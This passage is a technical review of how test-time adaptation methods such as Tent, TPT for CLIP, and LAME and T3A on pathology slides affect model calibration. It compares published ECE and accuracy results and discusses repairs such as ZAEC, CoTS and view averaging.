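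This is good evidence that the entropy updates caused the tripling. Recomputed statistics carry nothing over from one batch to the next, so they can't produce a trend under constant noise. The experiment doesn't show that the model ended up worse than an unadapted one, because the recomputed statistics had probably already lowered the starting level.

Such a rise in confidence would change which of the camera's detections get checked. Suppose 100 detections a day have a confidence of 0.85, and 85 of them are right. They fall below the threshold, so a human checks them all and catches the 15 errors. Now suppose the fog gets no thicker and the threshold stays the same, but a few days of updates raise the confidence of the same kind of detection to 0.93 without correcting any labels. The detections then clear the threshold, and all 15 errors go through unchecked.

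Han, Yang and Kim found that Tent raised confidence at every severity of corruption, and more steeply when the corruption was heavier. A human operator needs the opposite pattern, because heavier corruption causes more errors. They argue that the gradient of Tent's entropy loss gives most weight to classes that are already likely, so it acts much like pseudo-labeling, in which a model trains on its own top labels as though they were correct.

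In *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, Amin and Kim (2024) looked for the same problem in several methods for unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) without the training data. One of their tests used Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several visual styles. Besides Tent, they tried T3A, which doesn't use a gradient. It classifies images by comparing them with an average for each class, which it builds from the test images with the lowest entropy.

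| Images | Entropy, unadapted | Entropy, Tent | Entropy, T3A | ECE, unadapted | ECE, Tent | ECE, T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 31.33% | 32.81% | 43.30% |
| Clipart | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.18% | 30.49% | 36.66% |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 19.40% | 20.65% | 22.45% |

In every row, the method that removed more entropy had the higher ECE. Tent raised ECE by only 1 to 2.5 points, and most of the miscalibration was present before adaptation. The paper's own method raised entropy on Art to 2.26 and lowered ECE to 11.07%, so the network was evidently overconfident.

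Amin and Kim suggest two causes. The first is that Tent's objective lowers entropy without any constraint. The second affects methods that use entropy to decide which images to trust. Entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, so it doesn't measure how strongly an image matches any class. In their invented example, an image with scores of 0.92 and 0.00 has an entropy of 0.86 bits, while one with scores of 6.1 and 6.5 has 0.97 bits. Judged by entropy, the first image looks more reliable, even though it hardly resembles either class.

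They also concede that lowering entropy sometimes improves calibration, because a model can be underconfident too. Their journal version, *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2025), keeps the central claim that methods that aim to reduce entropy produce badly calibrated models.

*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier paper often cited as evidence for the same point. It compared the calibration of two methods on VisDA-C, where a network trained on synthetic images classifies photographs into 12 classes. SHOT combines entropy minimization with pseudo-labels, while the paper's own method, AdaContrast, trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. SHOT was overconfident, with an ECE of 2.97%, compared with 0.65% for AdaContrast. In the worst bin, the gap between confidence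 and accuracy was 39.16 points for SHOT and 8.20 for AdaContrast.

Chen and colleagues credit the difference to avoiding entropy minimization, but the comparison can't establish that because AdaContrast also learns different features, corrects its pseudo-labels by polling similar images, and was more accurate (84.5% against SHOT's 78.3%). They also didn't report an ECE for the unadapted network. SHOT's ECE of 2.97% is low for a model that is wrong more than a fifth of the time. The bin with the 39-point gap can hold at most 7.6% of the predictions, since a larger share would make the ECE higher than 2.97%. Both methods started from a network trained with softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence and may have kept SHOT's calibration error down.

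Han, Yang and Kim measured a much larger ECE of 43.23% for Tent on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where its average accuracy was 53.83%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. They didn't report the unadapted model's ECE on PACS, so it isn't clear how much of the error Tent caused.

### The net effect on calibration

Han, Yang and Kim measured calibration for three versions of a model on the same images: unadapted, with recomputed statistics only, and with Tent. They used wide residual networks on three benchmarks at the highest severity. (TinyImageNet-C is a corrupted set of small images in 200 classes.)

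| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Unadapted | 81.73% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Statistics alone | 85.46% | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 87.84% | 5.49% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Unadapted | 53.25% | 17.71% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Statistics alone | 60.74% | 8.32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 64.31% | 8.93% |
| TinyImageNet-C | Unadapted | 35.12% | 16.17% |
| TinyImageNet-C | Statistics alone | 39.60% | 13.66% |
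| TinyImageNet-C | Tent | 39.83% | 13.82% |

Tent improved calibration overall on all three datasets, and it cut ECE by about half on the two CIFAR sets. All of that improvement came from the statistics, and adding entropy minimization raised ECE by 0.64, 0.61 and 0.16 points. The order of the three was the same when the researchers averaged over all five severities.

Assuming the networks were overconfident in every bin, the entropy updates on CIFAR-10-C raised average confidence by 3.0 points, from 90.3% to 93.3%, while accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Most of the extra confidence was therefore justified. An operator who cares about accuracy as well as calibration might reasonably accept the 0.6-point increase in overconfidence.

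Pseudo-labeling did much worse in the same test. On TinyImageNet-C, it nearly doubled the unadapted model's ECE, to 30.95%, and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. It may make predictions more confident, as entropy minimization does, but evidently to a much greater degree.

These runs were short. With batches of 200 on the CIFAR sets, Tent makes only 50 updates per corrupted set. Zhou and Levine measured the effect of more updates. They tested smaller residual networks on the CIFAR sets at the highest severity, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C over all severities. On the CIFAR sets, they also ran Tent through the test images five times.

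| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Unadapted | 59.90% | 24.89% | 0.622 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Statistics alone | 82.36% | 12.04% | 0.291 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent, one pass | 84.29% | 11.19% | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent, five passes | 85.16% | 11.91% | 0.260 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Unadapted | 35.72% | 38.83% | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Statistics alone | 57.58% | 23.77% | 0.640 |
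| CIFAR-100-C | Tent, one pass | 62.46% | 22.80% | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent, five passes | 63.46% | 25.92% | 0.599 |
| ImageNet-C | Unadapted | 41.79% | 6.44% | 0.715 |
| ImageNet-C | Statistics alone | 51.54% | 17.09% | 0.656 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent, one pass | 57.06% | 3.42% | 0.554 |

On the CIFAR sets, one pass of Tent gave a slightly lower ECE than the statistics alone, the opposite of what Han, Yang and Kim found. In both studies the difference was no more than a point, so over a short run entropy minimization seems to have little effect on calibration in either direction. Four more passes made ECE worse on both sets. On CIFAR-100-C the extra passes raised accuracy by one point, but if the network was overconfident throughout, they raised average confidence by about four. Even the Brier score got worse there, although it rewards the extra accuracy. Accuracy was still rising at that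 point, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have let Tent continue. (With much longer adaptation, accuracy can fall too.)

The pattern was different on ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics made ECE much worse, and Tent then brought it below the unadapted model's. The recomputed statistics probably left this network underconfident, which Tent corrected by raising confidence. ECE alone can't confirm this, but Zhou and Levine's averages of ten networks support it. Averaging lowers confidence, which would normally improve the calibration of an overconfident network. Here it raised ECE further, to 25.94% with recomputed statistics and 10.10% with Tent, even though it also made the predictions more accurate.

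Nado and colleagues found that recomputing batch-normalization statistics improved a single network's calibration on ImageNet-C. Zhou and Levine's network was probably less overconfident initially, so the same loss of confidence made it underconfident. Whether Tent improves or worsens calibration therefore depends on the network's initial confidence as well as the number of updates.

Models without batch normalization show the effect of entropy minimization by itself, with no gain from recomputed statistics to offset any harm to calibration. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on a Vision Transformer through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, without resetting it in between. Adaptation reduced the error from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised ECE from 5.3% to 12.6%. If the adapted model was overconfident throughout,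 its average confidence rose by at least 12 points, while its accuracy rose by less than 5. The changes in corruption may have contributed to the worse calibration.

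## Adapting vision-language models such as CLIP

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can sort images into classes that a user describes in words, without labeled examples of those classes. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The usual method for adapting CLIP at test time minimizes the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does, but adjusts the class descriptions instead of the image network. CLIP is already fairly well calibrated, so a method that raises its confidence usually makes its calibration worse.

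### How CLIP turns similarity into confidence

CLIP has one network that converts images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. A user writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a person" or "a photo of an animal". CLIP scales all embeddings to length 1 and compares the image's embedding $v$ with the text embedding $t_k$ of each class:

$$z_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{0.01}$$

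The product $v \cdot t_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which measures their similarity. CLIP learned the divisor of 0.01 in training. Dividing by it turns a difference of 0.01 in similarity into a difference of 1 in the scores, which softmax converts into probabilities.

Suppose the thermal camera uses CLIP, and a warm shape has a similarity of 0.27 to "person", 0.25 to "animal" and 0.22 to "vehicle". Multiplying these by 100 gives scores of 27, 25 and 22. The confidence in "person" is then 0.88, so the system sends the shape to a human. If a slight change in the prompt lowers the similarity to "animal" to 0.24, the confidence rises to 0.95 and the system handles the shape by itself.

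*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) measured the calibration of an unadapted CLIP built on a Vision Transformer. Its average ECE was 4.33% over eleven image datasets and 4.98% over four natural variants of ImageNet: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP built on a ResNet-50 had a higher average ECE on the variants, 7.09%, mainly because its ECE on ImageNet-A was 21.24%.

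### Test-time prompt tuning

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as TPT. In its usual configuration, it goes through five steps for each image:

1. It makes 63 randomly distorted copies of the image, which gives 64 views including the original.
2. CLIP classifies all the views, and TPT keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
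3. TPT averages the predicted probabilities of those six and computes the entropy of the average.
4. It takes one gradient step to lower that entropy. The step changes only the numbers that represent the prompt's words ("a photo of a").
5. CLIP classifies the original image with the new prompt, and TPT then restores the old one.

The entropy of the average prediction is low only if CLIP is confident about each view and its predictions agree. If it gives 0.9 to "person" for one view and 0.9 to "animal" for another, the average is split almost evenly between the two. TPT therefore pushes the predictions toward a common label, which is reasonable because mild distortion shouldn't change what an image shows. But the gradient doesn't depend on the true label, just as with Tent, and the six views are the ones CLIP was already most certain about.

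TPT needs this reset after every image. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy eventually fell to about 3% when updates were allowed to accumulate. It also found that TPT raised the Vision Transformer's average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants from 57.20% to 59.91%, but made almost no difference on corrupted images (25.51% and 25.55%).

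TPT tunes the prompt on the selected views but makes its final prediction from the original image. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions from the selected views and the original image still disagreed for 20.9% of images after tuning.

Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and store past examples. TDA keeps the embeddings of images that CLIP classified with low entropy, sorted by predicted class. When a new image resembles the stored images of a class, TDA raises that class's score, and it uses a second store to lower the scores of classes that CLIP might confuse with that class. DMN builds a new classifier from stored embeddings. ECALP links images and class descriptions in a graph and spreads labels along the links. The stored labels are CLIP's own predictions, so a confident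 mistake can raise the score of the same wrong class for similar images later.

### Calibration in the TTA-VLM benchmark

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods, eight episodic and seven online, on 15 datasets in a benchmark called TTA-VLM. All the methods started from the same weights and the same basic prompt, which many earlier comparisons had not ensured.

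These are some of the averages for CLIP with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and its four variants. TPS is an episodic method that shifts each class's text embedding directly.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 44.19% | 6.07% |
| TPT | 47.21% | 16.44% |
| C-TPT (TPT with a calibration term) | 46.24% | 12.01% |
| TDA | 45.78% | 11.53% |
| DMN | 47.69% | 20.15% |
| TPS | 47.03% | 36.50% |
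| ECALP | 46.06% | 52.95% |

TPT raised accuracy by 3 points and ECE by more than 10. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 50% to 64%, but its accuracy rose by less than a quarter as much. Sheng and colleagues report 60 ECE values for adapted models on these five datasets, and 59 are higher than the unadapted model's. The exception is TDA on ImageNet-R, where ECE fell from 0.98% to 0.88%.

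In Sheng and colleagues' measurements, DMN raised ECE by 14 points, more than TPT did, although they describe DMN's effect on calibration as modest.

ECALP is the most striking case because it is a good classifier. On the benchmark's ten other datasets, it had the best average accuracy, 59.38% against 55.84% for the unadapted model. On the ImageNet sets, however, its accuracy was 46.06% and its ECE was 52.95%, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. A system that sent predictions with confidence below 0.9 to a human would send almost none, even though the model would be wrong more than half the time. ECALP's graph-based scores probably need rescaling before they are used as probabilities.

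A deployed system also receives images that belong to none of its classes. To test this, Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from each of the ten other datasets and treated images of the removed classes as unknown. They measured how well confidence separated known from unknown images using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image of a known class gets higher confidence than a random image of an unknown one. Guessing scores 50%. The unadapted model averaged 66.20% and TPT 64.60%. All seven episodic methods for which they report results averaged below the unadapted model, by 0.6 to 4.1 points.

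The decline in AUC is smaller than the loss of calibration, but it shows that adaptation also changed the order of the confidences. AUC depends only on that order, so an increase in confidence that preserved it would have left AUC unchanged. Instead, adaptation raised the confidence of some unknown images above that of known ones. Even before adaptation, confidence did not reliably separate known from unknown images. On photographs of aircraft, the unadapted model's AUC was only 31.04%, so unknown aircraft usually got higher confidence than known ones.

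The size of the effect depends on the model. Liang and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a vision-language model with a different training loss. On the four ImageNet variants, TPT raised SigLIP's ECE from 8.00% to 9.43% and its accuracy from 67.35% to 68.23%. Both changes were much smaller than for CLIP.

### Higher confidence in unchanged predictions

These averages mix the effects of new labels and new confidence. In August 2026, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, separated the two. They ran CLIP's Vision Transformer on ImageNet-A with and without adaptation, and selected the images for which both versions predicted the same class. Accuracy on these images can't change, so any change in ECE comes from confidence alone. (DPE is an online method that adjusts a text and an image embedding for each class.)

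| Method | Share of images with the same prediction | Change in confidence (points) | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.85% | +12.90 | +10.50 |
| TPS | 65.89% | +29.74 | +20.34 |
| TDA | 89.93% | +8.78 | +8.59 |
| DPE | 61.21% | +29.48 | +19.18 |

Jiang and colleagues call this prediction-preserving sharpening. It happens with methods that work quite differently, including TDA, which has no gradient step. In every row, ECE rose by less than confidence did, so the model must have been underconfident on some of these images, but less than half of the increase in confidence corrected that.

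Two other experiments support this explanation. Liang and colleagues kept TPT's predicted classes but replaced its confidence on each image with the unadapted model's, which removed much of the calibration error. Choi and colleagues tested TPT's objective on DTD, a dataset of texture images. They found that it lowered entropy almost as much for wrong predictions (by 0.44) as for correct ones (by 0.50), and that average confidence on wrong predictions was 0.609 after adaptation.

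The effect on handoff can be large even though no label changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera classifies 1,000 images and adaptation changes none of its predictions:

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Images that pass the threshold | 400 | 650 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 90 |
| Error rate without a human check | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Images for a human to check | 600 | 350 |

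If the original 400 images all still pass, the 250 new ones contain 70 errors, an error rate of 28%. Adaptation takes the system from well within the operators' limit of one error in ten to above it. Accuracy over all 1,000 images is unchanged, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the problem, and operators could easily mistake the lighter workload for an improvement.

A higher threshold would restore the original split if adaptation had preserved the order of the confidences, but adaptation raises confidence by different amounts on different images. Finding that threshold also requires labeled images.

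### Spreading the text embeddings apart

The first repairs changed what TPT optimizes. *C-TPT* (2024) reports that prompts with better calibration tend to place the text embeddings of the classes further apart. Its method adds a term to TPT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda D$$

Here $D$ is the average distance of the class embeddings from their center, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Tuning the prompt now both lowers entropy and spreads the embeddings.

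Two class embeddings can be far from the center and still close to each other, so Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, push the embeddings toward right angles with one another. *A-TPT* argues that neither distance from the center nor right angles always give the best separation, and maximizes the diversity of the angles instead. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) pretrains the prompt so that tuning starts in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the prompt have little effect on the loss.

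In September 2026, Liang and colleagues compared several repairs on the Vision Transformer, including their own two, CoTS and E-CoTS:

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
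| O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SaLS | 65.20% | 9.94% | 60.74% | 10.98% |
| CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 5.30% |
| E-CoTS | 65.22% | 4.31% | 62.95% | 5.38% |

Spreading the embeddings restored most of the calibration but lost much of the accuracy gained by adapting. On the ImageNet variants, TPT raised accuracy by 3.5 points, but O-TPT raised it by only 0.3. O-TPT's ECE was also almost identical to the unadapted model's. O-TPT may work largely by canceling TPT's update, in which case an operator could get nearly the same result with less computation by not adapting the model.

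It isn't clear why spreading the embeddings should improve calibration. If all class embeddings were identical, every class would get the same score and confidence would be as low as possible. Moving them apart allows higher confidence. The evidence is mainly a correlation, and good calibration may cause the spread instead of resulting from it. On DTD, Choi and colleagues measured a spread of 0.32 for TPT, 0.47 for O-TPT and 0.50 for their own method, which has no term for spread.

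These fixes rely on the correlation holding for new images and new classes, and on a value of $\lambda$ that suits those images and classes. They do not directly use the unadapted model's confidence.

### Restoring the unadapted model's uncertainty

Other fixes keep TPT's update and rescale the scores afterward, on the assumption that the unadapted model's confidence is approximately right. SaLS, an early example, rescales the adapted scores so that the range from highest to lowest matches the range before adaptation. It preserved accuracy but lowered ECE by only about a point. Jiang and colleagues point out that the range depends on only two scores and doesn't capture how probability is spread over the other classes.

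Their own method, ZAEC, uses entropy, which depends on all the classes. CLIP classifies each image with and without adaptation. If adaptation lowered the entropy from its original value $H_0$, ZAEC divides the adapted scores $z$ by the smallest temperature that restores it:

$$T^* = \min\{T \ge 1 : H(\text{softmax}(z/T)) = H_0\}$$

If entropy rose or stayed the same, ZAEC does nothing. Like all temperature scaling, this leaves the predicted class unchanged.

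Suppose the unadapted scores for a warm shape are 2, 1 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.83. Adaptation changes the scores to 4, 1 and 0, which raises the confidence to 0.94. Dividing these scores by a temperature of about 2.3 returns the entropy to 0.83 and lowers the confidence to 0.69, and the shape goes to a human again. The confidence is slightly different from the original 0.67 because the remaining probability is split differently between the other two classes.

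Jiang and colleagues applied ZAEC to five adaptation methods on the four ImageNet variants, where the unadapted model had an average accuracy of 57.19% and an ECE of 4.97%. They compared it with ordinary temperature scaling, which needs labeled data to choose one temperature for all images. (DLAE is a 2026 method that adjusts the scores.)

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, no repair | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ZAEC |
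|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 59.80% | 12.09% | 6.74% | 5.64% |
| TPS | 63.23% | 28.47% | 14.14% | 8.19% |
| TDA | 58.51% | 10.93% | 7.05% | 5.59% |
| DPE | 63.87% | 22.37% | 10.80% | 6.68% |
| DLAE | 64.09% | 21.47% | 10.26% | 6.67% |

ZAEC had the lowest average ECE in every row, although it always remained slightly above the unadapted model's. It suits methods such as DPE and DLAE particularly well, because they gain more than six points of accuracy but are badly overconfident without correction.

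ZAEC worsens calibration where the unadapted model was underconfident. The clearest case is Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, where CLIP's ECE was 5.07% because it was right more often than its confidence implied. DPE raised confidence and cut ECE to 1.69%, but ZAEC then brought it back up to 5.38%. The same happened with TPT, which improved calibration on three (Caltech101, pets and cars) of the eleven datasets that Jiang and colleagues tested outside the ImageNet variants. ZAEC worsened TPT's ECE on only those three.

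Liang and colleagues' first proposal, CoTS, matches confidence instead of entropy. For each image, it picks the temperature that brings adapted confidence closest to unadapted confidence on the six most certain distorted views. On the ImageNet variants, this more than halved TPT's ECE without reducing its accuracy. CoTS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Across seven phrasings such as "a blurry photo of a", ECE ranged from 12.07% to 19.30% with TPT alone and from 5.07% to 5.95% with CoTS.

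CoTS has the same weakness as ZAEC, and on Caltech101 it raised TPT's ECE from 4.36% to 6.13%. It also can't remove overconfidence that the model had before adaptation. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP had an accuracy of 21.87% before adaptation and, if it was overconfident throughout, an average confidence of about 43%. CoTS reduced TPT's ECE there from 30.96% to 17.52%, which is still far too high for a handoff threshold to be useful. The thermal camera could have the same problem, since good calibration on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee good calibration on thermal images. Its operators would need labeled thermal images to find out.

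### Matching or averaging the views

The August 2026 proposal by Choi and colleagues drops entropy minimization altogether. Their method classifies the distorted views and combines the predictions into a target $p_{\text{aug}}$. It then adjusts the prompt so that the prediction $p$ for the original image moves closer to the target, by minimizing

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}} \parallel p) = \sum_k p_{\text{aug},k} \log \frac{p_{\text{aug},k}}{p_k}$$

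This is zero when the two predictions are equal. If the views disagree, their average prediction spreads probability over several classes, so the model's confidence on the original image can fall. TPT's objective only minimizes entropy.

Before averaging, the method gives each view its own temperature, $T = 10 - 9.9\,c$, where $c$ is the view's confidence. This sharpens the predictions of views with a confidence above about 0.91 and flattens the rest. A view with a confidence of 0.5 gets a temperature of about 5, so it has little influence on which class the target favors.

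On ten datasets, this raised accuracy from TPT's 64.62% to 65.71% and cut ECE from 11.67% to 3.65%, below the unadapted model's 4.67%. On the ImageNet variants, ECE was 3.55%, compared with 11.99% for TPT and 5.04% without adaptation, but accuracy was 0.3 points lower than TPT's. Entropy fell by about 0.25 for correct predictions and rose by about 0.14 for wrong ones. The average confidence of wrong predictions on DTD was 0.355 instead of 0.609.

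This method relies on CLIP being less certain, or less consistent, across the views when it is wrong, whereas ZAEC and CoTS need the unadapted confidence on the original image to be right. If CLIP confidently mistakes a deer for a person in every view, the target is confident too and the update reinforces the mistake. Calibration also remained worse than the unadapted model's on some datasets, including EuroSAT's satellite images, where ECE was 9.56% compared with 7.40% for the unadapted model.

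E-CoTS, the second September proposal, adds averaging to CoTS. After rescaling, it combines the prediction for the original image with the average prediction for the selected distorted views. It gives the original more weight when the class embeddings are similar to one another, because confidence is then a less accurate indicator of which views are reliable. On the ImageNet variants, E-CoTS was 2.2 points more accurate than TPT and had less than half of TPT's ECE.

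Most of that benefit doesn't require prompt tuning. Liang and colleagues averaged the unadapted model's predictions across views in the same way. On the ImageNet variants, this gave 61.86% accuracy and an ECE of 5.03%, compared with 60.74% and 11.90% for TPT. On the eleven other datasets, it gave 65.21% accuracy and an ECE of 4.00%, compared with 65.19% and 11.30% for TPT. Huang and colleagues likewise concluded that adaptation gains on CLIP depend more on the quantity and quality of the views than on heavier optimization.

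However, calibration depends heavily on how a system combines the views. ZERO, which takes a vote among the most certain views, was slightly more accurate on the ImageNet variants, at 62.42%, but had an ECE of 19.54%. Voting discards the probabilities, so six views that each favor "person" by a narrow margin count as a unanimous vote.

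## Natural shifts in hospital slides, road scenes and military sensors

Most of the calibration damage described so far occurred on photographs, many of which researchers had corrupted with software. On real shifts in medical images, the harm is less consistent. In the largest test, most adaptation methods barely changed calibration, but three made it somewhat worse and one made it much worse. There are only a few calibration results for road scenes, and apparently none for adapted models on military sensors.

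### Tissue slides from different hospitals

Hospitals stain and scan tissue in different ways, so a classifier trained on one hospital's slides often does worse on another's. In August 2026, Bahumanya and colleagues tested adaptation on two collections of such slides. Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labeled as tumor or normal, and the models adapted to each hospital separately. NCT-CRC-HE contains images of nine types of colorectal tissue, and the models trained on 100,000 images before adapting to about 7,000 from an independent group.

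The researchers used five architectures: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3), two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16), and Phikon-v2, a foundation model for pathology. They ran 17 methods, including the unadapted baseline, 174 times each, for a total of 2,958 runs.

They measured how well the models separated the classes by the AUC. On Camelyon17, this is the chance that a random tumor patch gets a higher tumor probability than a random normal patch. These are some of the average changes from the unadapted model:

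| Method | How it adapts | Change in AUC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Minimizes entropy | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| EATA | Minimizes entropy on selected images and protects important weights | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SAR | Minimizes entropy on reliable images and favors flat regions of the loss | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| CoTTA | Learns from a running average of its own weights | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Recomputed statistics | Replaces the stored means and variances | −0.016 | +0.010 |
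| ROID | Weights images by certainty and diversity, and corrects for class proportions | −0.039 | +0.020 |
| LAME | Smooths predictions across similar images | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| T3A | Compares images with class templates | −0.134 | +0.199 |

Twelve of the 16 adaptation methods changed the average ECE by no more than 0.002. But no method raised the average AUC by more than 0.001, so there was almost no benefit to weigh against the risk. Accuracy could have changed more than AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. The paper gives changes in ECE without the starting levels, so a change of zero could mean that a model was either well calibrated or badly overconfident both before and after adaptation.

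Recomputing statistics probably harmed the networks it affects more than the average shows. The transformers, which account for just over half of the runs, have no batch normalization, so the method should leave them unchanged. If their scores did not change, ECE rose by about 0.021 in the two convolutional networks and AUC fell by about 0.033. But on corrupted CIFAR images, the same step roughly halved ECE. Perhaps the stored statistics still suited most of these slides, as they did the photographs in ImageNet-V2.

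### How LAME and T3A change predictions

LAME and T3A keep all the network's weights fixed and change only the last step, which turns the network's output into a probability for each class.

LAME assumes that images with similar embeddings probably belong to the same class. It starts with the network's own probabilities $q_{ik}$ for image $i$ and class $k$, and repeatedly adjusts them toward the predictions for similar images in the batch:

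$$p_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{q_{ik}\,\exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{jk}\bigr)}{\sum_l q_{il}\,\exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{jl}\bigr)}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ measures the similarity of images $i$ and $j$. Suppose the network gives a patch a tumor probability of 0.60, and its three neighbors each have a weight of 1 and a tumor probability of 0.70. One round raises the patch's probability to 0.83. The neighbors' probabilities usually rise too, so the next round raises the patch's probability further. If the neighbors had each had a probability of 0.70 for "normal" instead, the patch would have switched to "normal" with a confidence of 0.69.

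The formula treats each neighbor as additional evidence. But a model can make the same mistake on patches that look alike, for example because of an unfamiliar stain, and then agreement between their predictions doesn't justify more confidence. ECALP, the graph-based method for CLIP whose confidence was close to 99%, spreads labels in a similar way.

T3A replaces the final classification layer with templates:

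1. It starts each class's template from the layer's existing weights for that class.
2. When a new image arrives, it adds the image's embedding to the store for the class that the network predicts.
3. It keeps only the embeddings with the lowest entropy in each store and averages them to update the template.
4. It scores the image by how closely its embedding matches each template, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

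If the network confidently labels normal patches as tumor, their embeddings enter the tumor store and pull the tumor template toward normal tissue. That would worsen both AUC and calibration. Confidence can also be miscalibrated when the templates are good, because training fitted the original layer's scores to the labels, but nothing fits the template scores to the new labels. Bahumanya and colleagues didn't separate these two causes. Their result agrees in direction with Amin and Kim's test on everyday objects, in which T3A raised ECE by 3 to 12 points.

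Leaving the network unchanged doesn't itself ruin calibration. SICL, a method that only rescales confidence, lowered the average ECE by 0.001.

### Silent calibration failures

Bahumanya and colleagues define a silent calibration failure as a run in which AUC changes by less than 0.02 while ECE rises by more than 0.05. They found 54 such runs, of which 31 used LAME (about 18% of LAME's runs), 20 used T3A (about 11% of T3A's runs) and three used other methods. T3A had fewer silent failures than LAME even though it raised ECE much more on average, presumably because many of its failures also changed AUC by 0.02 or more.

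If LAME raises the confidence of tumor predictions above the threshold for skipping a pathologist's review without changing their ranking, no pathologist checks them, but AUC stays the same. An evaluation that reported only AUC would miss this failure.

Heat maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, wouldn't reveal the problem either. Pathologists sometimes use them to check a model, and the study mainly examined whether adaptation changes them. LAME and T3A left the maps unchanged because they don't alter the network that produces them. CoTTA changed the maps more consistently than almost any other method, but its average ECE stayed the same. After the researchers controlled for the change in AUC, the correlation between map stability and the change in ECE was only 0.089.

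### Why Tent did little harm

Tent roughly tripled the calibration error over one stream of noisy CIFAR-10 images, but on tissue slides it had no effect on average. This difference has several possible causes, and the study tests few of them directly.

Tent took a single gradient step per batch, but Bahumanya and colleagues also tried two, four and eight. The heat maps changed more with each increase. They didn't report ECE for these runs, so the experiment shows that more steps change the network more, but not that they make it overconfident.

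The streams were also limited to 15,000 patches per hospital, and the study didn't vary their length. Stream length can't be the whole explanation, because a CIFAR-10-C test set has only 10,000 images. The researchers measured ECE after adaptation had finished, so averaging over the early part of the stream didn't dilute the effect either.

Adaptation could change only the last normalization blocks and the final layer of the transformers and the foundation model. Their heat maps hardly changed, with stability scores of at least 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for ResNet-50 and 0.806 for EfficientNet-B3. This is a good reason to expect little change in their calibration too, but the paper doesn't report ECE by architecture, so the averages might combine no change in the transformers with some change in the convolutional networks.

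Tent's result is still odd, because the original Tent also recomputes the batch statistics, and that step alone raised ECE. Either the entropy updates offset that increase or this version of Tent treated the statistics differently. On ResNet-50, Tent disturbed the heat maps much less than recomputing the statistics did (0.895 against 0.633), which suggests that it handled the statistics differently. But on EfficientNet-B3 the two scores were almost equal, at 0.482 and 0.479.

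An average of zero can also hide opposite effects, such as a rise in ECE at one hospital and a fall at another. The count of silent failures partly checks for this. Fourteen adaptation methods other than LAME and T3A produced only three in 2,436 runs, so large rises in ECE with a stable AUC were rare. The count excludes ECE rises of up to 0.05 and runs in which AUC changed by 0.02 or more.

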